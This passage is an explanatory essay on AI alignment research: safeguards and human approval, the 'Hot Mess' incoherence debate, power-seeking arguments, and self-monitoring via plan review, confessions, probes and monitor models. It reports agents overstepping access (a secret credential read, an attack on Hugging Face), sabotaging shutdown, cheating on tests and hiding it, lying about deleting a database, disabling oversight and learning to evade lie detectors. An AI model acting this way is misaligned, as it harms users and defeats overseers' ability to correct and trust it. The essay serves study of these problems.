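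Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* deals with the most extreme case, in which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He uses "first critical try" for the first time this is true, if it ever is. One of the four versions he distinguishes involves a single AI agent that could take over alone. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants AI development to stop, argues that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal.

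This is partly compatible with Garriga-Alonso's claim that people can fail many times and still be OK, because developers can have many low-stakes tries before they reach a high-stakes one. The main question is whether the lessons from those tries carry over, since a high-stakes failure could leave nobody able to retrain the AI. Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Once an AI reliably follows instructions on safe inputs and can't fake its good behaviour, he argues, the remaining problem is to get it to follow them on dangerous inputs too.

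### Großmann's case that rare failures dominate

Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, partly because even a tiny failure rate produces many failures once people use a system millions of times. He adds that an AI able to copy itself could spread one failure to many other systems. The failure rate also may not stay low, because competition can favour systems that perform well and persist over systems that stay aligned. He cites experiments with self-evolving agents (agents that modify themselves) in which deviations spread over repeated rounds of adaptation.

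The exposure argument is weaker than it sounds because large numbers of failures become a disaster only if some of them are irreversible or if they build on one another. A million misfiled invoices, for example, are a bigger nuisance than ten thousand, but still not a disaster.

Großmann's points about copying and competition are stronger because they undermine the assumption that the model's factors stay fixed. If competition raised the deviation rate by 20% a year (another invented number), expected disasters would grow about sixfold in ten years. But developers also choose which systems survive and can favor the more reliable ones. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious acts about half as often as its predecessor. So the drift Großmann describes is a real possibility but not inevitable.

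Großmann also cites a proof that, for sufficiently general systems, no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether an action will cause harm. He accepts that such worst-case results leave room for success in restricted settings. A safeguard can also avoid having to judge whether an action is harmful, for example by refusing every deletion, though it would then block some useful ones.

He grants that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. His argument works well against anyone who thinks making failures rare is enough, but less well against someone who wants to make failures rare and also limit the damage each one can do.

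### Can permissions, delays and approval keep errors small?

The people who give an AI access to their systems can limit the damage it does. They can withhold permissions, so that an agent that only needs to read a database can't change it. They can add delays, so that deleted files stay recoverable for a month and large payments wait a day. They can also require human approval for anything irreversible. Suppose permissions and delays alone made 99% of dangerous deviations harmless or reversible. In the worked example, the 10 dangerous deviations a year would fall to 0.1, and a monitor that caught 99% of those would leave one every thousand years.

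Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already works partly like this. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files freely because that changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because version control keeps the old versions. In "auto mode", riskier actions go to a classifier, an AI model that checks whether the user authorised them and blocks those that look dangerous.

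This is necessary because the company's models have deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and have tried to restructure a live database. In a later incident, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, which is good evidence that a barrier can stop an ordinary mistake from causing serious damage.

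Human approval works much less well in practice than in theory. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

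Adding human testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier let 116 of the commands through, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. So even a human and a machine can miss the same dangerous commands, perhaps because some look harmless to both.

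Anthropic was testing its own product just before making it the default. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so real users may be more careful. But real users approve 97% of such requests, while they reject 39% of plans. The difference suggests that approval works better when the AI asks rarely and about something worth reading.

If the AI asked for approval only before irreversible actions, a large company could easily pay for the reviewers. If 0.8% of a billion actions a year were irreversible, people would have to review 8 million. At a minute each, this is about 133,000 hours of work, or 67 full-time reviewers. Keeping the reviewers alert would be harder, and a minute may be far too short to judge a superhuman system's reasons for an action. If reviewers can't understand a request, they can refuse it and lose the benefit, or approve it on trust.

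People also remove barriers that slow them down. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, but only 67% of those for highly complex tasks did, even though mistakes in complex tasks are probably harder to spot.

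Experienced users make up for some of this by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that they let Claude Code run without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting is a sensible way to supervise an agent whose mistakes unfold slowly, but it won't help when one command does all the damage. A delay only helps if somebody spots the problem before the delay ends.

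Checks on single actions can also miss harm that comes from a series of permitted ones. Großmann describes a small hacking group that, without help, would give up when it met unfamiliar software. An AI explains how the software is built, interprets its logs and adapts some existing code. Each answer might be acceptable on its own, but together they make the break-in possible.

Some barriers also disappear without anybody deciding to remove them. Institutions that accept public comments or applications rely on submitting hundreds of them being a lot of work, and AI makes it easy. Großmann makes this point in reply to people who regard AI as a normal technology whose effects will always pass through human institutions. He agrees that they will, but expects the institutions to change under the pressure.

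The last barrier is to switch the system off. Sienicki and Sienicki think this works if people notice the danger in time, can reach every component involved, and can stop them without causing something worse. The third condition may be the first to fail. A hospital that relies on an AI to schedule operations and order drugs may have the right to turn it off but no staff left who can do the work without it. The hospital could keep that option by retaining people who know the old procedures and regularly practising a day without the AI, but it would give up some of the savings that made the AI attractive.

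## Do deviations become rarer or more dangerous as AI grows more capable?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* how very capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal its developers never intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal. These two kinds of failure call for different containment safeguards.

The researchers used a standard statistical method to split a model's error into bias, which stays the same on every attempt, and variance, which is the scatter between attempts. Total error is bias² + variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are completely inconsistent.

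Suppose two programming agents attempt a task many times, and ten tests check each attempt. Agent A always fails the same two tests. Agent B fails every test in a random 20% of its attempts and passes every test in the rest. Both fail 20% of the tests on average, so both have an error of 0.2. Incoherence is the share of that error due to variance. All of A's error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. B falls short by 0.2 on each test on average, so its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04. The other 0.16 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. Running B again will probably fix any particular failure, but running A again never will.

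Slips mostly show up as variance, and standing deviations mostly show up as bias. The match isn't exact, because a model that misreads the same date format every time has a bias without having a wrong goal.

### Longer tasks and larger models

The experiments date from the summer of 2025 and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an openly available family of models. All are much less capable than the models involved in the incidents of 2026. The tested models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to safety questionnaires on topics such as being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question.

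The clearest result was that models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much more scattered. In one case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this case for its unusually high variance.

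Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, which fits with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deviating less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. As the Qwen3 models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors became somewhat less consistent, but the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest ones.

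The researchers also trained tiny models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models bigger reduced their bias (systematic error) faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so their grasp of the goal improved faster than their ability to pursue it reliably. No one knows whether this carries over to a system with billions of times more computing power.

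### If failures look more like accidents than plans

Hägele and colleagues conclude in their blog post that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Accidents would be easier to contain than plans in some respects. Another copy given the same task would often get it right, so comparing several attempts would expose many errors. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. An AI also has no reason to defend or conceal a random error, and copies of one model would be unlikely to all make the same one at once.

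Accidents can still be disasters. An AI can reduce its errors on a science question by averaging 32 answers, but this doesn't work for irreversible actions such as deleting a live database. Hägele and colleagues make this point, and add that variance tends to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Both problems matter more as systems become more capable, because people give them longer tasks and more access.

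The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit the accident picture well. Nearly all the agents established on the message board joined in, which looks much more like bias than scatter, although the agents weren't acting independently. Such a failure would not surprise Hägele and colleagues, who think that if capable AIs are a hot mess, researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training goals.

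Commercial pressure may also reduce incoherence. The study grew out of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers. A commenter on the post pointed out that the incoherence that would make it hard for AIs to take over the world would also make it hard for them to compete with coherent AIs in the marketplace. The commenter was already planning for AIs about as messy as people, and didn't think this made them safe.

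### Does the measure show what it seems to?

The study drew sharp criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, yet it almost never fails. By this measure, a superintelligence could dominate humanity and still be more incoherent than humans. RobertM also objects that the tiny models' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is not evidence of whether a capable model would pursue the wrong goal.

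Members of the research team conceded some of this in the comments on RobertM's post. They agreed that the name had caused confusion and that parts of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. They revised the blog post, and the paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". But they defended the main idea, arguing that a model whose few errors are nearly all variance is much better to have because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. They said the framework also covers an AI that schemes against its developers, since it would consistently produce an outcome the developers don't want, which is bias. They also trust measured scaling trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superhuman systems.

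That last defence depends on the trends being real, and the one for model size probably isn't. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran made-up results through the original study's code. A model that gives the right answer 8 times out of 9 gets the maximum incoherence score of 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scores only 0.125. This is because, on multiple-choice questions, the formula bases a model's average answer almost entirely on its most common one. If that answer is right, the formula measures no bias and counts every error as variance.

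So a model can score as more incoherent simply by getting better. In the programming example, if Agent B improves until it passes each test 99% of the time, its incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.99, even though its results vary far less between attempts. Graham and colleagues tried four other measures of inconsistency on the original data, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of the three families, even on the hardest questions.

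They also ran their own test, in which each model answered 175 short, clear questions 20 times each. A judge model sorted the answers to each question into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's mainstream models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, so they rarely contradicted themselves. But Graham and colleagues don't claim this proves the models are coherent, and short questions reveal little about how a model would behave on a task that takes hours.

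The result for longer reasoning holds up better. Accuracy falls on questions that need more reasoning, and in Graham and colleagues' examples lower accuracy tends to mean a lower score, so the flaw they found doesn't obviously explain why the scores rose. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests another possible explanation, that for many questions a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only a few of the possible answers and a long one can justify more. Long attempts would then scatter more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This may not matter much for containment, because the errors would be just as scattered either way.

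*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives the size claim some support. It compares models with a stronger model, one fragment of text at a time. The scattered share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 49% for one with 14 billion. Chakrabarti also reports that a model's own uncertainty contains no sign of this part of the error, which would be bad for self-monitoring if true. But this is one researcher's preprint, and it measures scatter within an answer, not between attempts.

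### Why a small error in the goal can matter more

A consistent but slightly wrong goal is a different problem, and Hägele and colleagues' own framework suggests that it could become more important as models improve. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what developers wanted. More capable models should shrink the first gap, along with variance. They won't shrink the second, because they only get better at learning what the training rewards, even when that is wrong. The researchers therefore worry that the second gap will come to dominate the error where developers reward the wrong thing.

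Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some gap between what developers want and what a model learns is unavoidable. Developers can't express everything they want as a formula, so they train the model on a stand-in. The model learns even the stand-in imperfectly, because its size, training data and computing power are finite. For example, an image model trained mostly on pictures of insects on leaves may learn to detect leaves, and then miss an insect on an unusual background.

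Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimizes it hard enough. In a toy example with invented numbers, a company wants its support AI to solve customers' problems, but the AI has learned to want customers to stop complaining. The two goals match on 9,999 of every 10,000 ways to handle a case, because solving a problem usually ends the complaint. The remaining one is a trick, such as convincing customers that the fault was theirs, that ends complaints more reliably than any honest solution. The AI always picks the option that best serves its learned goal.

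| Options the AI considers for each case | Chance that it finds a trick and uses it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The AI has the same goal in every row, and only its ability to search changes. A company that tested the weakest version would see one bad decision in 1,000 and might reasonably call the AI mostly aligned. The strongest version uses the trick on nearly every customer, but the complaint figures would look excellent for every version.

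The company also couldn't work out the table in advance, because it wouldn't know that one option in 10,000 is a trick. Maier and colleagues argue more generally that some gaps stay harmless however hard a system optimises, that others eventually make it work against its developers, and that nobody can currently predict how much optimisation that takes. They want to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. However, they argue only that the harmful kind of gap is "plausibly" the default, and don't prove it.

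My toy example doesn't describe every AI. It assumes that the trick beats every honest solution, though a better search also finds better honest solutions. An AI that stopped at the first good-enough option would rarely find the trick, and one that also cared about honesty might find it and choose not to use it.

### Why some researchers expect catastrophe

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that an AI with such easygoing habits couldn't do the most valuable work, such as projects on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can give an AI the steps for such a project, so people have to specify the result and leave the AI to find a way there. It will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. They argue that an AI that gets past all of them will be well described as choosing its actions to bring about an outcome.

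Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. The AI also has to learn new facts and skills during the project, so the system that finishes the work differs from the one its developers tested. Barnett and Gillen expect the AI to end up with a goal its developers didn't intend, and since the project involves the equivalent of years of human labour, the AI will have many chances to do something irreversible. They don't think it has to be superintelligent or perfectly goal-directed for this to end in catastrophe.

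Barnett and Gillen accept that AIs can be both useful and safe on easier work, such as writing fairly simple code. This makes their argument hard to test with present systems, because they too would expect good behaviour on easy tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a small example of the mechanism, since they looked for another route when the permitted one failed. But they didn't need a grand goal of their own to cause trouble. Barnett and Gillen also warn that their report probably contains mistakes, and that some could change its conclusions dramatically.

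Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, accepts that AIs are helpful to most people most of the time, but attributes this to strange drives that happen to line up with helpfulness under ordinary conditions. It compares AI training to natural selection, which "trained" people to pass on their genes. People did this fairly well for most of prehistory, but then they invented birth control, which let them satisfy their evolved drives without having children.

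On this view, we can't tell a helpful AI from one with strange drives by its ordinary behaviour, so we have to look at how it acts in unusual or high-pressure situations. In one of the supplement's examples, a user caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks. The model apologised, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.

The evolution comparison is useful, but it leaves out a big difference between evolution and developers, who can look for odd cases and train on them. Evolution had no way to adjust people's drives in anticipation of contraception. How much this training helps depends on whether developers find the important cases while the AI is still weak enough to retrain. The supplement also acknowledges that language models are a noisy source of evidence and that superintelligence may work quite differently. Both points weaken confident predictions of disaster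 as much as confident predictions of safety.

### How far would an AI take a wrong goal?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these arguments skip a step (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). He points out that showing power would help an AI achieve its goals doesn't show that the AI would seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity for good. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI has other goals too, so anyone making these arguments has to show that it would sacrifice those goals for power.

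Thorstad gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, since its developers didn't intend this, but it isn't a cause for concern. He says a wrong goal can end in catastrophe only if one of two things is true. The AI may give human disempowerment far too little weight as a bad outcome, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it may value something else so highly that the amount it could realistically get outweighs even a properly weighted disaster, which he calls "rapid swamping".

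The tea example shows why capability matters. Suppose the AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000 units, and each extra cup of tea as a gain of a billionth of a unit. It would need a trillion extra cups to make disempowerment worthwhile. A present-day assistant could never produce that many, but a system with the same small error in its goal might if it could take control of the world's farmland. If the AI stopped valuing extra tea once everyone had had enough, though, no amount of power would make disempowerment worthwhile. The danger therefore depends both on the size of the error and on whether the AI can always want more of what it overvalues.

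Thorstad argues that the mathematics doesn't settle this either. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simple model of decision-making, it is usually better to keep options open than to be shut down. Here "usually" means for most of the ways the values an agent places on outcomes could be shuffled among them. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on the shuffled ones. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, where the AI can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. By the same mathematics, most agents would then tend to enter the network. The shuffling objection seems especially strong for a goal that is nearly right, since training that gets close to the intended goal doesn't assign values at random.

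I think Thorstad is right that the pessimists need to explain how badly an AI would underweight human interests, and that "slightly wrong" doesn't explain it. But his argument doesn't show that an AI will weigh those interests correctly, and Barnett and Gillen's point about the imprecision of training is a reason to doubt that it will. His argument also leaves plenty of room for harm short of disempowerment, as with the support AI in the toy example, which misleads nearly every customer without seeking power over anyone.

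### What better understanding would fix

Optimists also reply that a more capable AI should be better at working out what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that, when asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put a version of this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. It refused, on the grounds that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. He thinks worrying about such literal-minded disasters made sense when people expected to write an AI's goals as simple formulas, but makes much less sense for systems that understand ordinary language.

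Thorstad makes a similar case about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. Researchers once trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. In an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that a language model trained on text about nearly every human activity is much less likely to make that mistake, because it can explain what the keys are for.

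There is decent evidence that deviations caused by ambiguous instructions become rarer as AI grows more capable. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models working through a series of problems often sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. When other researchers made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared. A model that understood its users better might have worked out the priority without being told.

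Better understanding should reduce deviations that come from misreading an instruction, taking it too literally or not knowing what someone would obviously object to. It should also help fill some of the gaps developers leave when they can't foresee a situation. Many of Sol's minor coding errors could be of this kind.

Greater capability does much less to prevent deviations when the AI already understands what people want. GPT-4o's answer about tumours shows that it had this understanding, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that knowing what is friendly is poor evidence that an AI will act on it. Their example is chatbots that feed users' delusions, sometimes with terrible results, although the same chatbots will say that doing so is harmful. They allow that a chatbot may lose track of this knowledge hours into a conversation, in which case a better model might not. That explanation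 fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face less well, since they knew that the attack was out of bounds.

Understanding can even make things worse when an AI's goal is slightly wrong. The support AI would need to know its customers very well to convince them that they were at fault.

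## How can an AI monitor itself, and how much does it catch?

An AI that understands what its developers want can check its own conduct against that. The job includes noticing a deviation, judging it, stopping it and reporting it. Researchers have tried four methods, and each covers a different part of the job.

| Mechanism | When the check happens | Steps it can complete |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its plan against rules | Before acting | Noticing, judging and stopping, plus reporting if it asks a person |
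| The model reports on itself | After the task | Noticing, judging and reporting |
| Signals inside the model | During or after the task | Noticing; the rest depends on what developers connect the signal to |
| Another copy reads the record | Usually after the task | Noticing, judging and reporting |

While tracking down a notification bug, GPT-6 Astra took a secret credential to read Slack messages. Whether a self-monitoring check would have helped depends on when it happened and what it checked for.

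### Reviewing a plan before acting on it

Herd proposed an early version of this in 2023, in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*. A language model would compare an agent's plan with written rules before the agent carried it out. If the predicted harm was too great, the agent would drop the plan or at least ask a person. Anthropic had already used a similar check in "constitutional AI", in which a model compares its draft answer with written principles and rewrites it if it falls short. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers, whereas Herd's reviewer would veto or change individual plans while the agent was working.

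Herd's *System 2 Alignment* (2025) develops the idea. "System 2" is psychologists' name for slow, deliberate reasoning, and Herd expects developers to build more of it into agents. An agent would review its plans before using a tool or changing its own goals or memory, and would think harder about more important decisions. It might check whether an action would spend the user's money in a way they'd dislike, or whether a new subgoal breaks its rules. Herd also wants it to review changes in its beliefs. For example, an agent that came to believe that "person" means any sentient being would apply its rules about people differently, even though nobody had rewritten them.

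Herd thinks companies will build such reviews for commercial reasons, because long tasks need them. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each of five subtasks right has only a 59% chance of getting them all right. He points out that people also make plenty of mistakes on long tasks, but are fairly good at catching them. If the agent caught and fixed 80% of its errors (an invented figure), its success rate would rise to 98% per subtask and about 90% for all five.

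Herd doubts that asking an agent whether it really wants to take an action is enough, because an agent that planned the action will usually answer yes. He prefers to ask a different model, or a fresh copy that has seen less of the conversation. An agent can reach a bad goal through a long chain of reasoning or pick one up from hostile text on a web page. A fresh copy hasn't seen that reasoning or text, but it shares any faults that come from the model's training.

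A reviewer also needs some way to enforce its decision. This is easiest when ordinary software holds back the action until the reviewer approves it, as in Claude Code's auto mode. It is harder when the agent reviews its own actions in its chain of thought. Herd says that inserting "no, do something else" into that reasoning and letting the agent resume may not change what it does, and he has no good solution. The agents that attacked Hugging Face continued even after recognising that the attack was out of bounds.

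OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", announced in December 2024, trains a model to do this kind of review. Developers put safety rules in the prompt and collect answers whose reasoning refers to them. They then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on those answers, so that it learns to recall the rules. Finally, another model, given the rules, scores new answers, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to good scores. Herd describes a test in which a forbidden request was written in cipher. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the request, reasoned that its rules forbade an answer, and refused.

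Herd found OpenAI's tests fairly convincing but thought the method had so far only shaped the habits of a model without strong goals. OpenAI and Apollo Research tried it on agents in 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues report training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to recall and apply a short set of rules, most importantly against covert actions and strategic deception. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

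Both rates fell by about 97%, but this would be a catch rate only if the models still formed covert plans as often as before and then dropped them. The training may instead have made such plans rarer, or made the models better at recognising tests. Schoen and colleagues found that the models often wrote that they were being evaluated, and that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. They also found more misbehaviour when they probed harder. The result is good evidence that models can learn to apply written rules in unfamiliar tests, but weaker evidence about what they do when they don't suspect a test.

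Herd returned to the subject in February 2026 with *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and "slop" here means work that is convincing but wrong. He cites a study that compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more of their time than the models did deciding how to approach a problem and whether their approach was working. The models often rechecked claims they had already verified. They had many of the right skills but didn't use them unless prompted.

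Better metacognition could help a model recognise, before it cheats on a software test, that cheating goes against most of its training and instructions. It could also stop a model from saving a stray new goal to its memory and marking it high priority. But Herd warns that a misaligned system with better metacognition would just be more consistently misaligned. The calendar agent whose goal is to avoid clashes, for example, would use it to catch the occasional clash it had let through by mistake.

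In the Slack case, a review before acting would probably have worked if the rules said that an agent may use only the credentials it has been given. Astra would have had to ask the user for access, which would have caused a short delay. With a vaguer rule against causing harm, a reviewer might well have approved the plan, since reading a few messages to find a bug looks harmless. A fresh copy of Astra reviewing the plan could also have the same habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

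### Asking the model what it did

Garriga-Alonso is optimistic partly because he has observed that models admit to cheating when asked, but they don't always do so. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) mentions a coding agent from the software company Replit that reportedly deleted a company's live database and then lied about it when the user questioned it. The paper also cites tests in which o1 took actions such as disabling an oversight mechanism and then mostly stuck to denying them. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to answer honestly.

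*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method of asking a model for a "confession" after it has answered. The confession is a full account of whether the answer followed the letter and spirit of the instructions. During training, the researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated and admitted it therefore kept any reward it got by cheating and received another for the admission. This gives a model little reason to hide what it did, but confessing does nothing to discourage the cheating.

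They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to bring out misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure understates the problem because it includes runs in which the model had nothing to confess. When the model misbehaved, it confessed about three-quarters of the time on average. The training improved its honesty only modestly, which suggests that much of its tendency to confess predated the training.

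Li and colleagues tested whether training a model to admit small mistakes would teach it to admit serious ones. They wrote 385 high-school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on two short conversations about each. The model answered correctly in one and falsely in the other. In both, it was then asked whether its answer was true, and it replied honestly. The training set contained only these 770 conversations, and none mentioned a hidden objective.

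They then gave the model longer jobs of 20 to 150 turns, each with a second objective that it was instructed to keep secret. In one job it had to book flights for conference visitors, but only on American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. In another it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

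The original GPT-4.1 always denied it, but the retrained model nearly always admitted it. It also almost never confessed to a hidden objective when it didn't have one, with a false-alarm rate of 0–1%. Li and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in an F1 score:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Recall is the share of real hidden objectives that the model reports, and precision is the share of reported objectives that are real. The score is 1 when both are perfect. The retrained model scored 0.98 on average, and the original scored 0.

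Getting the details of the secret objective was harder. Questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the job. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then allowing longer answers helped, because the model tended to build on its first honest reply. The model denied more when the researchers opened with a broader question. Asking whether it had done anything harmful also worked less well, partly because some objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful.

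Li and colleagues also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let slip that it had a second objective. The cover story did not change how much the model revealed in three of the four jobs.

These results are impressive for so little training, but the setting was favourable because the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, where the model could read it. A standing deviation that comes from training may not be written anywhere, and the model may not regard it as hidden or even as a deviation, so the calendar agent could honestly deny having a secret goal. The retrained GPT-4.1 also pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before, so a developer would have learned about the shared location only afterwards.

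Asking Astra about hidden objectives would probably have missed the Slack case, because Astra was working on what the user had asked for. A confession would have had a better chance of catching it, because it covers each instruction and limit in turn. But Astra would have had to recognise that using the credential was a breach, and the confession would have come only after it had read the messages.

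### Looking for signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may reveal things that it doesn't report. As a language model works, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these while a model gives honest and dishonest answers, and then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that tells the two apart:

*score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b*

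The *a*s are the activations, and fitting the probe sets the weights (the *w*s) and the constant *b*. A high score suggests a lie. The probe is separate from the model, so this is self-monitoring only in the loose sense that the evidence comes from inside the model. Running the probe on every answer takes little compute, and the model doesn't have to cooperate.

Garriga-Alonso pointed to an experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) as a reason for optimism. They used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward during training. In his summary, the rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, even though they kept the same detector throughout and the model had ample opportunity to learn to fool it. He wondered whether reducing lying could really be that easy.

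Cundy and Gleave's own conclusions in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* are more mixed. In some set-ups the model learned to fool the detector and kept deceiving in more than 85% of cases. It was more likely to become honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. Using a probe in training can therefore make a model more honest or teach it to lie in ways the probe no longer detects.

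Another approach is to test whether a model can read its own internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text written in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated task. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the thought about 20% of the time at the most effective settings. It almost never reported one when Lindsey hadn't added anything.

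Lindsey also made it look as though the model had answered a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said it was an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having said it. This suggests that the model was checking the word against some trace of what it had been about to say. That is a real form of self-monitoring, but 20% is far too low for a dependable alarm, and someone who can alter the trace can fool the model.

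Models also have useful information about their own uncertainty that they don't always use. Herd describes researchers who trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to estimate whether its answer would be correct. Other software could then use these estimates to cut unnecessary reasoning without reducing accuracy. The signal didn't transfer very well between topics, though. In another study he cites, models trained to reason were often worse than ordinary ones at declining unanswerable questions. Some expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a confident final answer.

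Asking a model how sure it is gives a rougher guide. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that models, like people, are usually right more often when they say they are confident, but that both are overconfident. It adds that part of the problem may be how models communicate their uncertainty. If so, models already have information about how likely they are to be right, and better training could help them report it.

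A lie detector wouldn't have reacted when Astra took the credential, because Astra wasn't making any claims. It might have reacted later if Astra had written a misleading account of how it found the answer. To catch the act itself, developers would need a probe for overstepping, which requires a good collection of examples in which the model knew it was overstepping.

### Having another copy read the record

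OpenAI uses a second model to check the coding agents its own staff work with. Tarre reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) that the monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and covers the company's standard internal deployments. It reads the agents' actions and reasoning, looks for conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and passes suspicious cases to people. When the agent also runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one copy of the model is checking another.

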